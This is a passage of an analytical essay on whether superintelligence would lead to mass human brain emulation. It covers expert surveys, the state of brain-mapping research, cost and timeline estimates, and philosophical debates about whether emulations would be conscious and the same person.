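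The more of this chemistry matters, the less engineers gain by copying the brain instead of understanding it. Mandelbaum thinks emulation would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term if it required copying the brain molecule by molecule. If consciousness instead depends on biological tissue itself, he thinks emulation faces a deeper problem.

Mandelbaum also questions whether the emulated researchers would do any research. A billion extra minds will not solve a problem unless they want to or somebody has designed them to, and engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it would not know how to give it a goal. Human desires seem to involve feelings, so a copy without feelings might also lack desires, and perhaps beliefs, since many philosophers hold that nothing can have beliefs without desires. The engineers would then have "giant calculators" that they could neither understand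 nor direct.

The argument about chemistry works best against a plan to run a bare connectome, which Sandberg and Bostrom did not propose. Their roadmap also covers identifying cell types and estimating values for each part of the model, and they call the choice of relevant properties a crucial issue. The argument about motivation is less convincing. A program that reproduced the causes of a chemist's behaviour would go to work whether or not it had feelings, and one that did not would have failed as an emulation. But Mandelbaum needs only a modest conclusion, which is justified. As long as nobody knows how much detail an emulation requires, nobody knows how far away it is, and emulation lacks the clear measure of progress that was supposed to set it apart from AI.

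### What machine learning achieved

Forecasts from this period are now mainly of historical interest. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated from computer hardware to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned the prediction. In 2010 Chalmers thought that software was the main obstacle and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040. In a 2014 working paper that Mandelbaum cites, Sandberg put the chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064 at 50 per cent.

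Leading AI researchers showed little faith in the emulation route when surveyed in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46 per cent of respondents from AGI conferences chose whole-brain emulation, while no respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI did.

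Machine learning then went well past anything emulation research had produced. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, a relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem is that the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, grows unmanageably as the table gets larger. Nobody has emulated a human brain or even mapped all the connections in one.

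AI also now has measures of progress of the kind that Sandberg and Bostrom found missing. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the longest tasks that models completed with 80 per cent success in April 2026 at an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, because models reach the top scores. They also find that forecasts of AGI have moved substantially earlier over the past five years. They see real predictive value in trends in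 computing power, investment and the returns from larger models, all of which forecasters can follow without knowing anything about brain scanning.

These systems are neural networks, which Sandberg and Bostrom describe as combinations of simplified neurons and simple wiring that can learn to recognize patterns. They are not copies of brains, because nobody takes their wiring from a particular brain and their internal rules do not match any brain's. Language models learn from what people have written, so they are much more like the chatbot trained on Anna's letters than like the emulated Anna.

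So machines can do difficult intellectual work without engineers first copying a brain. These systems are not yet superintelligent, and machine learning may stall before it gets there. But emulation would not be an obvious remedy, because it is also unclear whether emulated brains could be extended to superintelligence. Emulated scientists might discover whatever was missing, but so might ordinary scientists with help from AI. There is therefore no good reason to believe that superintelligence requires emulation.

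The effect on the entailment claim depends on how much of its support came from the route. Let r be the probability that superintelligence, if it arrives, arrives by way of emulation. Let a be the probability of mass emulation in that case, and b its probability if superintelligence arrives in some other way. The probability of mass emulation given superintelligence is then

P(M | S) = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

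Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.9 and b is 0.4. A reader of the roadmap who thought in 2008 that the two routes were equally likely (r = 0.5) should have put P(M | S) at 0.65. If the record of machine learning has since reduced r to 0.02, P(M | S) falls to 0.41, and nearly all of that comes from b. The success of machine learning is almost no evidence about b, since a superintelligence built without emulation could still produce emulations afterwards.

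### What 67 experts expected

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people who had thought about the subject. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. In February and March 2025, they gave probabilities on several of these questions and explained their reasoning, which took the median participant 68 minutes. The survey counted only digital minds that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human.

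The median participant thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone will eventually create one. The median estimates for different kinds of system were:

| Kind of system | Could have subjective experience in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 50% |
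| Others, such as quantum computers or brain-inspired chips | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

Participants thus considered brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience, but thought machine learning was more than three times as likely as brain simulation to produce the first digital mind. The share for human emulation alone is at most 15 per cent, because that figure also covers simulated animal brains.

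Participants who explained why they chose machine learning pointed out that such systems already exist and attract most of the money. They thought that brain simulation lacked adequate scanning, hardware and computing power, and one mentioned past projects, including part of Europe's Human Brain Project, that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals". On this view, emulations are likelier than machine-learning systems to be conscious if anyone builds them, but will come first only if work on machine-learning minds stalls. Some participants were less sure that machine learning could produce experience, because it might lack a necessary kind of recursion, in which, roughly, a system's activity feeds back into itself. Others replied that a machine-learning system can in principle approximate any computation, including those a brain emulation would perform.

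Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that the first digital minds would arrive before AGI, which they defined as an AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median estimate was 27.5 per cent. Answers clustered near zero and around 50 per cent, and very few participants thought it likely. The median is low partly because participants had to allow for the possibility that digital minds never arrive.

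Participants who expected AGI to come before digital minds argued that companies have stronger incentives to build AGI, that useful work doesn't require experience, and that AGI would make digital minds much easier to create. Another argument was that governments or companies would probably have to coordinate a halt to AGI based on machine learning for a brain emulation to come first. On the other side, a few participants suggested that having experiences may require less intelligence than doing every job, or that conscious AI systems may already exist.

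The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds, and most participants reported some connection with communities that take the idea seriously, such as effective altruism. The median researcher on digital minds gave a 50.5 per cent chance that one would exist by 2040, compared with a median of 15 per cent among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. A survey of 582 AI researchers, which Caviola and Saad cite for comparison, produced similar dates for conscious AI, so the sample's lean may not have distorted the timing much, but it could have had more effect on estimates of what is possible in principle.

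Caviola and Saad appear not to have published a second round. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (September 2026) still relies on the 2025 figures. Those figures predate the mathematical results of late 2026, which might have led participants to expect AGI sooner without changing their views on what can be conscious.

For one question, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median participant expected digital minds to match the combined capacity for welfare of a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation, and of a trillion within ten. These digital minds need not include any emulated humans, so the result is not a forecast of mass emulation. Participants suggested that machine-learning minds might multiply quickly while brain simulations faced more barriers.

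The survey also had no questions about how many emulations would eventually exist or whether superintelligent machines would make them. In written answers, though, participants suggested that AI could speed up the arrival of whole-brain emulation, and that the desire to upload gives people a reason to develop it.

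## Whether superintelligence would make human brain emulation feasible

A superintelligence developed without brain scanning could still invent the technology for emulation afterwards. This is the strongest ground for the entailment claim. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided they could keep it under control. Bostrom applied this idea to emulation in a 2003 essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee, including uploading, space travel, the end of ageing and the revival of frozen patients. In *Superintelligence*, he conjectured that unless research effectively stops, our civilization will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

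The argument's premises are that superintelligent machines would do research far better and faster than people, and that physics allows a human brain to be emulated. If both are true, emulation should become feasible soon after superintelligence arrives.

How soon depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. Suppose a project would take human scientists ten years, eight for analysis and design and two for waiting while tissue grows and instruments run. Machines that think a thousand times faster would cut the eight years to about three days, but the project would still take two years. In general, if a fraction p of the work is physical and machines speed up the rest by a factor s, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

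1 / (p + (1 − p)/s).

This can never exceed 1/p, however intelligent the machines are. In the example p is 0.2, so the limit is five.

### Worms, fish, flies, mice and people

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, is the best survey of the field. It compares progress in five species since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

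| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Simulated by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading unfinished | Single circuits, such as one that holds a fish in place in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brain and nerve cord | Simplified model of the whole brain |
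| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Very simplified neurons in human numbers, to test the computers |

In the human sample, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

The worm C. elegans is the most discouraging case. Any modern laptop could run a model of all its neurons, but forty years after biologists mapped their wiring, the most advanced simulation, BAAIWorm, covers fewer than half of them and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical.

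One reason is that the worm's wiring is a poor guide to where signals go. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and no simulation of the worm includes them. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

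Another approach is to train a neural network on recordings of activity without modelling the underlying biology. One team did this with recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in the team's results continued, predicting roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main problem with models of the brain is a shortage of data. Researchers rarely have both a wiring map and a recording of activity from the same animal. No method captures individual spikes, the brief pulses most neurons use to signal, in over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about one per cent of a mouse's brain and about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's, though the zebrafish recordings measure activity only about once a second. Recording individual spikes across a whole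 mammalian brain will probably remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, because physics limits what instruments can detect from deep inside living tissue.

Mapping dead tissue has no such limit, since researchers can spend years imaging a preserved brain under a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then applying that knowledge to large brains for which only the structure is known, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

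The cost of mapping neurons has fallen steeply. Tracing and checking one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, in 2025 dollars. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. To map a brain for $10 billion, the cost would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron. Much of the saving so far came from software that traces neurons automatically, and better AI would make that work cheaper still.

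### The virtual fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards a banana, stopped to clean itself and then ate. A couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. According to Carboncopies, the news immediately drew millions of views. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the brain to a simulated body.

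Eon Systems' technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined existing parts. The brain was a model published in 2024 by Philip Shiu and others, with about 140,000 simplified neurons wired according to the fly's connectome. Shiu is also a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. The body came from a different group and has 87 joints that move in a physics simulator.

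The two parts exchange information every 15 milliseconds. The program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons, so sugar on a leg, for instance, excites the neurons that taste sugar. It then computes the brain's response, reads a few of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands to a fly's body, and passes those commands to controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon Systems calls the simulated vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

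Critics had asked for this kind of detail. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a blogger wondered how the brain model could control the body when it seemed to lack anything like a spinal cord. The blogger also asked whether the model showed any known sign of working memory, such as the activity pattern that tracks which way a fly is heading.

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington replied with a parody. In *The digital sphinx*, they used a roundworm's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. They kept the worm's network fixed and trained other networks to translate between it and the body, rewarding them when the legs moved like a real fly's. The simulated fly learned to walk even though its connectome came from an animal without legs.

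The parody is a good argument against treating a lifelike walk as proof of a faithful brain model. It is less decisive against Eon, because the company had not trained its brain model in this way and had at first disclosed too little for anyone to build a fair copy to test. A reviewer of the paper for the journal *eLife* also pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might have supplied a rhythm that suits walking. Another reviewer wanted the experiment repeated with a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's, to show whether the connectome contributed anything.

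Despite the criticism, Shiu's original model supports a more limited conclusion, that a connectome contains a good deal of information about behaviour. The model used only the wiring, very simple neurons and informed guesses about which synapses excite and which inhibit, and it correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But a fly's behaviour also depends on more than its brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map of the fly's whole nervous system and its links to the rest of the body. The map suggests that many local circuits share the control of behaviour, so an emulator who copied only the brain would miss some of it.

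The virtual fly was clearly not a copy of a particular fly. Carboncopies responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success, which Zanichelli and colleagues had also found missing. Without them, a company could announce the first human upload with no better evidence than a video.

### What a human emulation would still need

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the most detailed estimate of what a superintelligence would change. Its author, who posts as djbinder, appears to be the researcher described in AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder*, who has a doctorate in physics and studies existential risks for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder drew mainly on the *State of Brain Emulation Report* and used the AI model Claude for many of his calculations. He also credits Claude with the appendices.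 He calls the estimates rough, and they are reliable to within a factor of ten at best.

Binder divides the work into scanning a particular brain and learning the rules by which neurons operate. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Binder allows 100 bits to describe each synapse, which gives 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about two petabytes. That is at least seventeen times Moravec's estimate of the storage needed to encode a human brain. The raw scan images would need about a million times more storage than the finished description.

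Binder calculates that one electron microscope could scan a human brain in 190,000 years, so finishing in a year would take 190,000 microscopes and cost around $100 billion in total. He prefers expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak the tissue in a gel and swell it to 16 or more times its original size. Ordinary light microscopes can then make out the synapses, and fluorescent antibodies can mark proteins that an electron microscope doesn't distinguish.

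The best current version of this method would need about 900,000 microscope-years to scan a human brain. Faster microscopes would reduce this to 16,000, but so far they work only at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers can make them sharp enough without losing speed, 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers could finish the scan in a year. The parts for the microscopes would cost one or two billion dollars.

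A finished scan would be a record of one moment. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for a brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), is too general to show what else is needed, so it helps to split the state in two. Let a(t) be the electrical activity of the neurons at time t, which changes within milliseconds, and w(t) the strengths of the synapses, which change over minutes, hours and days. With I for the input from the senses, the model needs two rules:

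a(t+1) = F(I, a(t), w(t)) and w(t+1) = w(t) + G(a(t), w(t), c(t)),

where c(t) stands for the chemistry of the brain at that time, including hormones and the effects of sleep.

F describes how neurons respond. Biophysicists have tested equations for it over decades, and Binder considers it manageable, although nobody knows how simple a model neuron can be. G, which describes how the brain changes, is much harder. Most existing simulations set it to zero, so w never changes.

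With G at zero, the emulated Anna would keep her old memories, including the afternoon at the lake, but she could not learn Italian or form other lasting memories, which consist largely of changed synapses. If a visitor introduced himself, she might greet him by name while her neural activity still carried it. Once that activity faded, nothing in the model would differ from before he spoke, and he would have to introduce himself again every few minutes for as long as the program ran. Binder suspects that a model without change would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

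Small errors in G could also change a person. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotions, sedatives such as Valium impair memory formation, and lack of sleep seriously impairs learning. All three affect the chemistry that G has to describe. People can lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and talk, however, which suggests that moment-to-moment thinking is more robust. Binder infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules of change might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years, recognizable but with a different temperament. That difference would matter greatly to Anna's family but perhaps much less to an employer.

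Measuring G is difficult because the methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each sample shows only a single moment. Binder proposes growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in known ways, preserving them after different intervals and examining them. He doesn't know how many measurements the task requires, but a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

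Scientists may need to do this work only once, whereas each person would need their own scan. Binder thinks people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in the rules by which it changes, so what scientists learned for Anna would largely apply to everyone else.

### What a superintelligence could skip

Much of the remaining work is intellectual, and a superintelligence could do it almost at once. In the human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the software's tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take them 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. Binder expects superintelligence to remove this obstacle. Superintelligent machines would also design better experiments and microscopes, and might work out part of G by simulating the molecules in a synapse. With current methods, simulation costs at least a thousand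 times as much per measurement as growing real neurons. No algorithm can make real neurons mature faster, but better algorithms could lower the cost of simulation.

The physical steps would limit how fast the work could go. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature. Preparing the tissue of a human brain takes several weeks, and adding microscopes would not shorten that. Researchers would also have to rehearse the whole procedure on a mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back to record a crucial protein they had missed.

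| Step | Binder's estimate | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Growing batches of neurons |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning, running and correcting each attempt |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemistry and the number of microscopes |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order. Binder estimates that they would take about six months in total if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but thinks more than a year is more likely. A cautious team might also want to try the process on monkeys before people.

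For comparison, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, suggested in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that human scientists could produce the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if they first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He added that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Binder suspects that even this would be a generic brain that cannot learn. If Schons and Binder are both roughly right, AI able to do the research would shorten the wait from decades to a year or a few years.

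Binder's fastest schedule looks too fast. Finishing a scan in two to four months instead of a year would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable ones a year. New microscope factories would have to be running within months of superintelligence arriving. Testing also adds delay. Tests on an emulated mouse can show whether the emulation runs and whether it remembers a maze, but not whether a person's character would drift over a year. The surest way to find that out is to run an emulated person for a year.

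In other respects he may be too cautious, because he assumes the machines will improve on known methods rather than replace them. He doubts that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan, since any method has to extract petabytes of detail from a solid object the size of a brain. But he admits he has not tried hard to think of alternatives, as a superintelligence presumably would.

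### From one brain to many

If 16,000 microscopes together scanned one brain a year, they would need ten thousand years to scan a town of ten thousand people. Given enough computers, a single scan could still be copied enough times to produce mass emulation, so a large emulated population would consist, in the early years, of many copies of a few people.

Uploading most of humanity would take an enormous industry, which superintelligent machines might build. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Binder argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If microscope production grew at that rate, the number of brains scanned each year would pass a thousand after ten years and a million after twenty. These figures are extrapolations, and material shortages or political resistance could stop the growth much earlier. Still, they suggest that the cost of scanning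 would limit uploading mainly in the first decade or two.

Simulating people who never lived would avoid much of this expense. To make Tomas, engineers would need to know the rules F and G and have a good understanding of how human brains are usually wired, which they might get from a modest number of donated brains. They could then vary the wiring to make as many different people as they liked. Learning the rules would be as hard as before, but engineers wouldn't have to scan a brain for each new person.

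### Objections to the premise that physics allows it

Scanning a brain may always kill the person. Binder argues that there are physical barriers to scanning a living brain. A scanner has to resolve details of about 15 nanometres, and the finest functional MRI is several thousand times coarser. One kind of laser microscope has finer resolution, but can image only about a millimetre into the tissue. Getting petabytes of data out of a living head would also require a signal strong enough to carry them, and no known signal could do that without harming the brain.

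If he is right, Moravec's conscious patient on the operating table will remain fiction. But the entailment claim doesn't require scans to be harmless. Technicians could scan the brains of donors who had died, as they already do with small samples of tissue. Fatal scans would put off most healthy volunteers, but they wouldn't make emulation impossible.

Emulation may also require detail finer than the synapse. The worm's neuropeptides and Mandelbaum's argument about chemicals that alter whole circuits both support this concern. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists the required level of detail as a point of dispute, with candidates ranging from simple connections to membrane states and chemical concentrations. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of different molecular labels, while expansion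 microscopy can now handle about twenty.

Capturing more detail mostly makes emulation more expensive. Each round of staining marks four to six kinds of protein, so marking 200 kinds would take about forty rounds and raise the scanning time from 16,000 microscope-years to about 640,000. An economy that doubled every year could grow enough to cover the increase within about five years. Researchers can also find out which details matter by building models of worms and flies with and without each detail, and superintelligent machines would be good at planning such experiments.

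The worry is more serious if memory or character depends on something that vanishes when a brain dies or when technicians preserve it. There is some evidence against this. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes with old memories intact, so long-term memories must survive in some lasting structure. Preservation may not keep all of that structure, and nobody can be certain that it does until an emulation of an animal remembers what the animal learned.

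Some people doubt that a computer could reproduce what a brain does, for example because of Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem. But a system can be easy to simulate even if no fixed set of rules can answer every question about it. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever die out, but an ordinary computer can run the game perfectly, one step at a time. Similarly, an emulation only has to work out what the brain does next, not prove anything about it.

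Penrose's quantum processes would be a real obstacle if the brain used them. Chalmers replies that engineers could build devices to exploit the same processes. Emulation would then remain possible in principle, but we could no longer assume that ordinary computers would be enough, or that copying would be cheap enough for mass emulation. Penrose's main evidence was the insight of mathematicians, but ordinary computers produced the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This removes much of the reason to suspect that brains are not computable, though it doesn't show that they are.

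None of these objections shows that emulation is impossible, so the speed-up argument seems broadly right. If superintelligent machines exist and somebody wants them to develop human emulation, they will probably make it possible within years rather than generations. This is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs or how well preservation keeps that detail. Superintelligence would make mass emulation much more likely, because without superintelligence it might take most of a century or never happen.

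But the argument supports only feasibility, which is one of the four conditions for mass emulation. People landed on the Moon in 1969, but after 1972 nobody went back for half a century because no government wanted to pay for it. A superintelligence, or whoever directs it, would have many other uses for the billions of dollars and tens of thousands of precision microscopes that emulation would require. The delay could also weaken one of the motives for emulation, because by the time technicians had finished the first human scan, other machines would already be doing most of the work that employers might have wanted emulated people to do.

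## Whether emulations would be conscious people, and who would choose to become one

An emulation could pass every test of memory and character without settling whether it has any experiences and, if it does, whether it is the same person whose brain was scanned.

Both doubts affect the entailment claim. If emulations are not conscious, a company that ran a billion of them would reproduce the behaviour of a billion people without creating any minds, so mass brain emulation would not count as mass emulation of minds. If emulations are conscious but uploading does not preserve the original person, there could still be a billion emulated people, but a dying woman would gain nothing for herself by being uploaded. She might still do it for her family, much as other people write memoirs, but she would have lost the main personal motive for uploading, which is the hope of going on living.

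### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Philosophers disagree about what makes a system conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Biological theorists hold that it depends on living tissue, or on something that living tissue does. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He grants that nobody can explain how silicon could give rise to experience, but adds that nobody can explain how neurons do so either. He knows of no difference in principle that would make only one of them capable of it.

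His main argument turns Moravec's story of gradual replacement into a thought experiment. Suppose that tiny robots replace Anna's neurons one at a time while she is alive and awake, and that each artificial part responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The argument then runs:

1. After each replacement, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so Anna behaves as she always did and still says that she is conscious.
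2. By the time the last neuron has gone, her consciousness has vanished at a single replacement, faded over many, or stayed throughout.
3. It does not vanish at a single replacement.
4. It does not fade.
5. So it stays, and the artificial system at the end is conscious.

In support of step 3, suppose that Anna's consciousness vanished when the robots replaced one cubic millimetre of tissue. They could have replaced the same tissue in ten smaller stages. Her consciousness would then either fade over the ten stages or vanish at one of them, and the robots could divide that stage again. If it still vanished suddenly however finely they divided the work, a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

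Step 4 depends on what fading would be like. Halfway through, Anna might see only in black and white, yet she would still praise the red of a neighbour's roses and believe nothing had changed. Chalmers doubts that a conscious person could be so wrong about her own experience.

Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same causal organization have the same kind of consciousness, even if one is a program running on a computer. He thinks consciousness depends only on organization, as being a computer does, which is why a simulated computer really is a computer. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on water.

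The best-known argument against this comes from John Searle, who imagines sitting in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper written in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules give as a reply and passes them back. The replies look to the people outside like a fluent speaker's, but Searle understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer is in the same position, since it also manipulates symbols by rule, and that no program could understand anything merely by running.

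Anyone who agrees with Searle and accepts steps 1 and 2 has to reject step 3 or step 4. It is easier to accept that the mind would fade. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar compares this fading to Alzheimer's disease. A patient with an electronic assistant that supplies forgotten names can hide some of the damage, but she probably knows the assistant is there. Someone whose neurons were replaced by unthinking chips would have no such clue. She would never notice her mind shrinking, because she would still do everything she used to do.

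Agar also doubts that an experiment could settle the matter. Surgeons might remove the parts of a volunteer's brain that do arithmetic, install an implant and ask whether multiplying five by five felt different. The volunteer would be aware of the answer, and perhaps of some intermediate steps, but she could not tell whether the implant was thinking or merely sending her reports of its calculations.

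Agar shows only that fading is coherent, not that it would happen. His view implies that a person could lose most of her experience without any change in what she remembers, believes or says. Chalmers's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that Anna keeps all her beliefs as chips replace her neurons. Fading would then make her wildly mistaken about her own experience. A follower of Searle would reply that chips hold no beliefs, so she would lose her beliefs along with her experiences. I find that strange, but the thought experiment doesn't rule it out.

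*Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) includes Chalmers's essay and a reply by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. According to Russell Blackford's introduction, Pigliucci objects to how Chalmers describes the dispute. In Pigliucci's view, biological theorists deny that a digital computer's information processing is enough by itself for consciousness. They agree that causal structure matters, and they don't insist that only living things can be conscious, since some unknown nonliving system might share the brain's powers.

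On this view, the argument's weak point comes before step 1, in the assumption that a part matching a neuron's inputs and outputs has copied everything relevant about it. Artificial neurons of the right kind might preserve Anna's mind even if a program that sent the same signals by radio from a data centre did not. Blackford makes the comparison with a computer model of a tornado, which can be accurate in every detail and never damage a house, because the damage comes from moving air. But he also points out that nobody has identified what in a brain corresponds to the moving air. Until somebody does, Pigliucci's objection is a reason to be unsure whether emulations would have minds, not a reason to think that they would lack them.

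Speed may be another problem. Agar notes that much of the brain's fastest work, such as judging the flight of a tennis ball, is unconscious, and he wonders whether thought can be too fast to be conscious. If so, an emulation running a million times faster than a brain would have no experiences, and slowing it down would remove one of the main attractions of uploading. A functionalist can answer that every process in the emulation speeds up equally, so each thought lasts as long as before relative to the others.

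The argument from gradual replacement makes it more likely than not that a very accurate emulation would be conscious. It gives much less support to the claim that a rough emulation would be, because it assumes perfect copies of the parts. It gives no support to the claim that a chatbot trained on Anna's letters would be conscious, because the chatbot has no parts that correspond to her neurons.

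### BioDave and DigiDave

An emulation might be conscious but not be the person it was copied from. Identical twins could have exactly similar brains and experiences, and killing one would still kill somebody. Chalmers therefore accepts that having the same organization as Anna is not enough to be Anna.

To bring out the problem, he imagines that a scanner copies a man called Dave into a computer without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave, with the old body, and DigiDave, in the computer. BioDave will naturally regard himself as the original, with the right to Dave's house and friends. The argument against uploading as survival has two premises:

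1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.

So when a scan destroys the brain, as any feasible scan probably would, Dave dies and DigiDave is a new person with Dave's memories.

One response is to reject premise 2 by adopting a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. BioDave is the closest while he exists, but if the scan destroys him, DigiDave takes his place. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to BioDave. If the scanner failed to destroy the brain as intended and the technicians found BioDave alive in the next room, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though nothing about DigiDave had changed.

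Many philosophers think that a person survives through psychological continuity, meaning that later memories, beliefs and intentions grow out of earlier ones in the right way. DigiDave seems to meet this condition, which is a reason to reject premise 1. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, an essay published by Carboncopies, questions why BioDave's opinion should settle the matter. DigiDave remembers deciding to upload and is as sure that it worked as BioDave is that it failed, but people tend to believe BioDave.

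But BioDave is psychologically continuous with Dave too. If both of them are Dave, they must be the same person as each other, and they plainly aren't once one is eating breakfast and the other is exploring a virtual city. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case, in which the halves of a brain go into separate bodies. He suggested that neither resulting person is identical to the original, but that the original stands in a special relation to both, and this relation is what matters in survival. An embryo that splits into twins is a natural example of branching. Chalmers considers Parfit's view the best reply open to an optimist about uploading, although it doesn't settle which of Dave's successors would own his house.

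Chalmers also gives an opposing argument, that a person could survive the gradual replacement of their brain. Suppose that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month. If he is still the same person after each replacement, he is the same person after a hundred months, when none of his biological brain remains.

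Arguments of this form can mislead. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. Perhaps survival comes in degrees and Dave dies gradually. But the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over a lifetime, and few people conclude that this is slowly killing them. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading would very plausibly preserve the person, especially if Dave stayed conscious throughout.

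He then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he presumably survives one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, and it is not obvious why that should kill him. This argument contradicts the one about BioDave and DigiDave, so at least one of the two arguments must have a false premise.

A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship when carpenters replace its planks over several years, but a replica built from scratch in another yard is a new ship. The difference may be that each stage of a gradually replaced brain directly causes the next, as in ordinary life, whereas a destructive scan turns the brain into a record that engineers later use to build an emulation.

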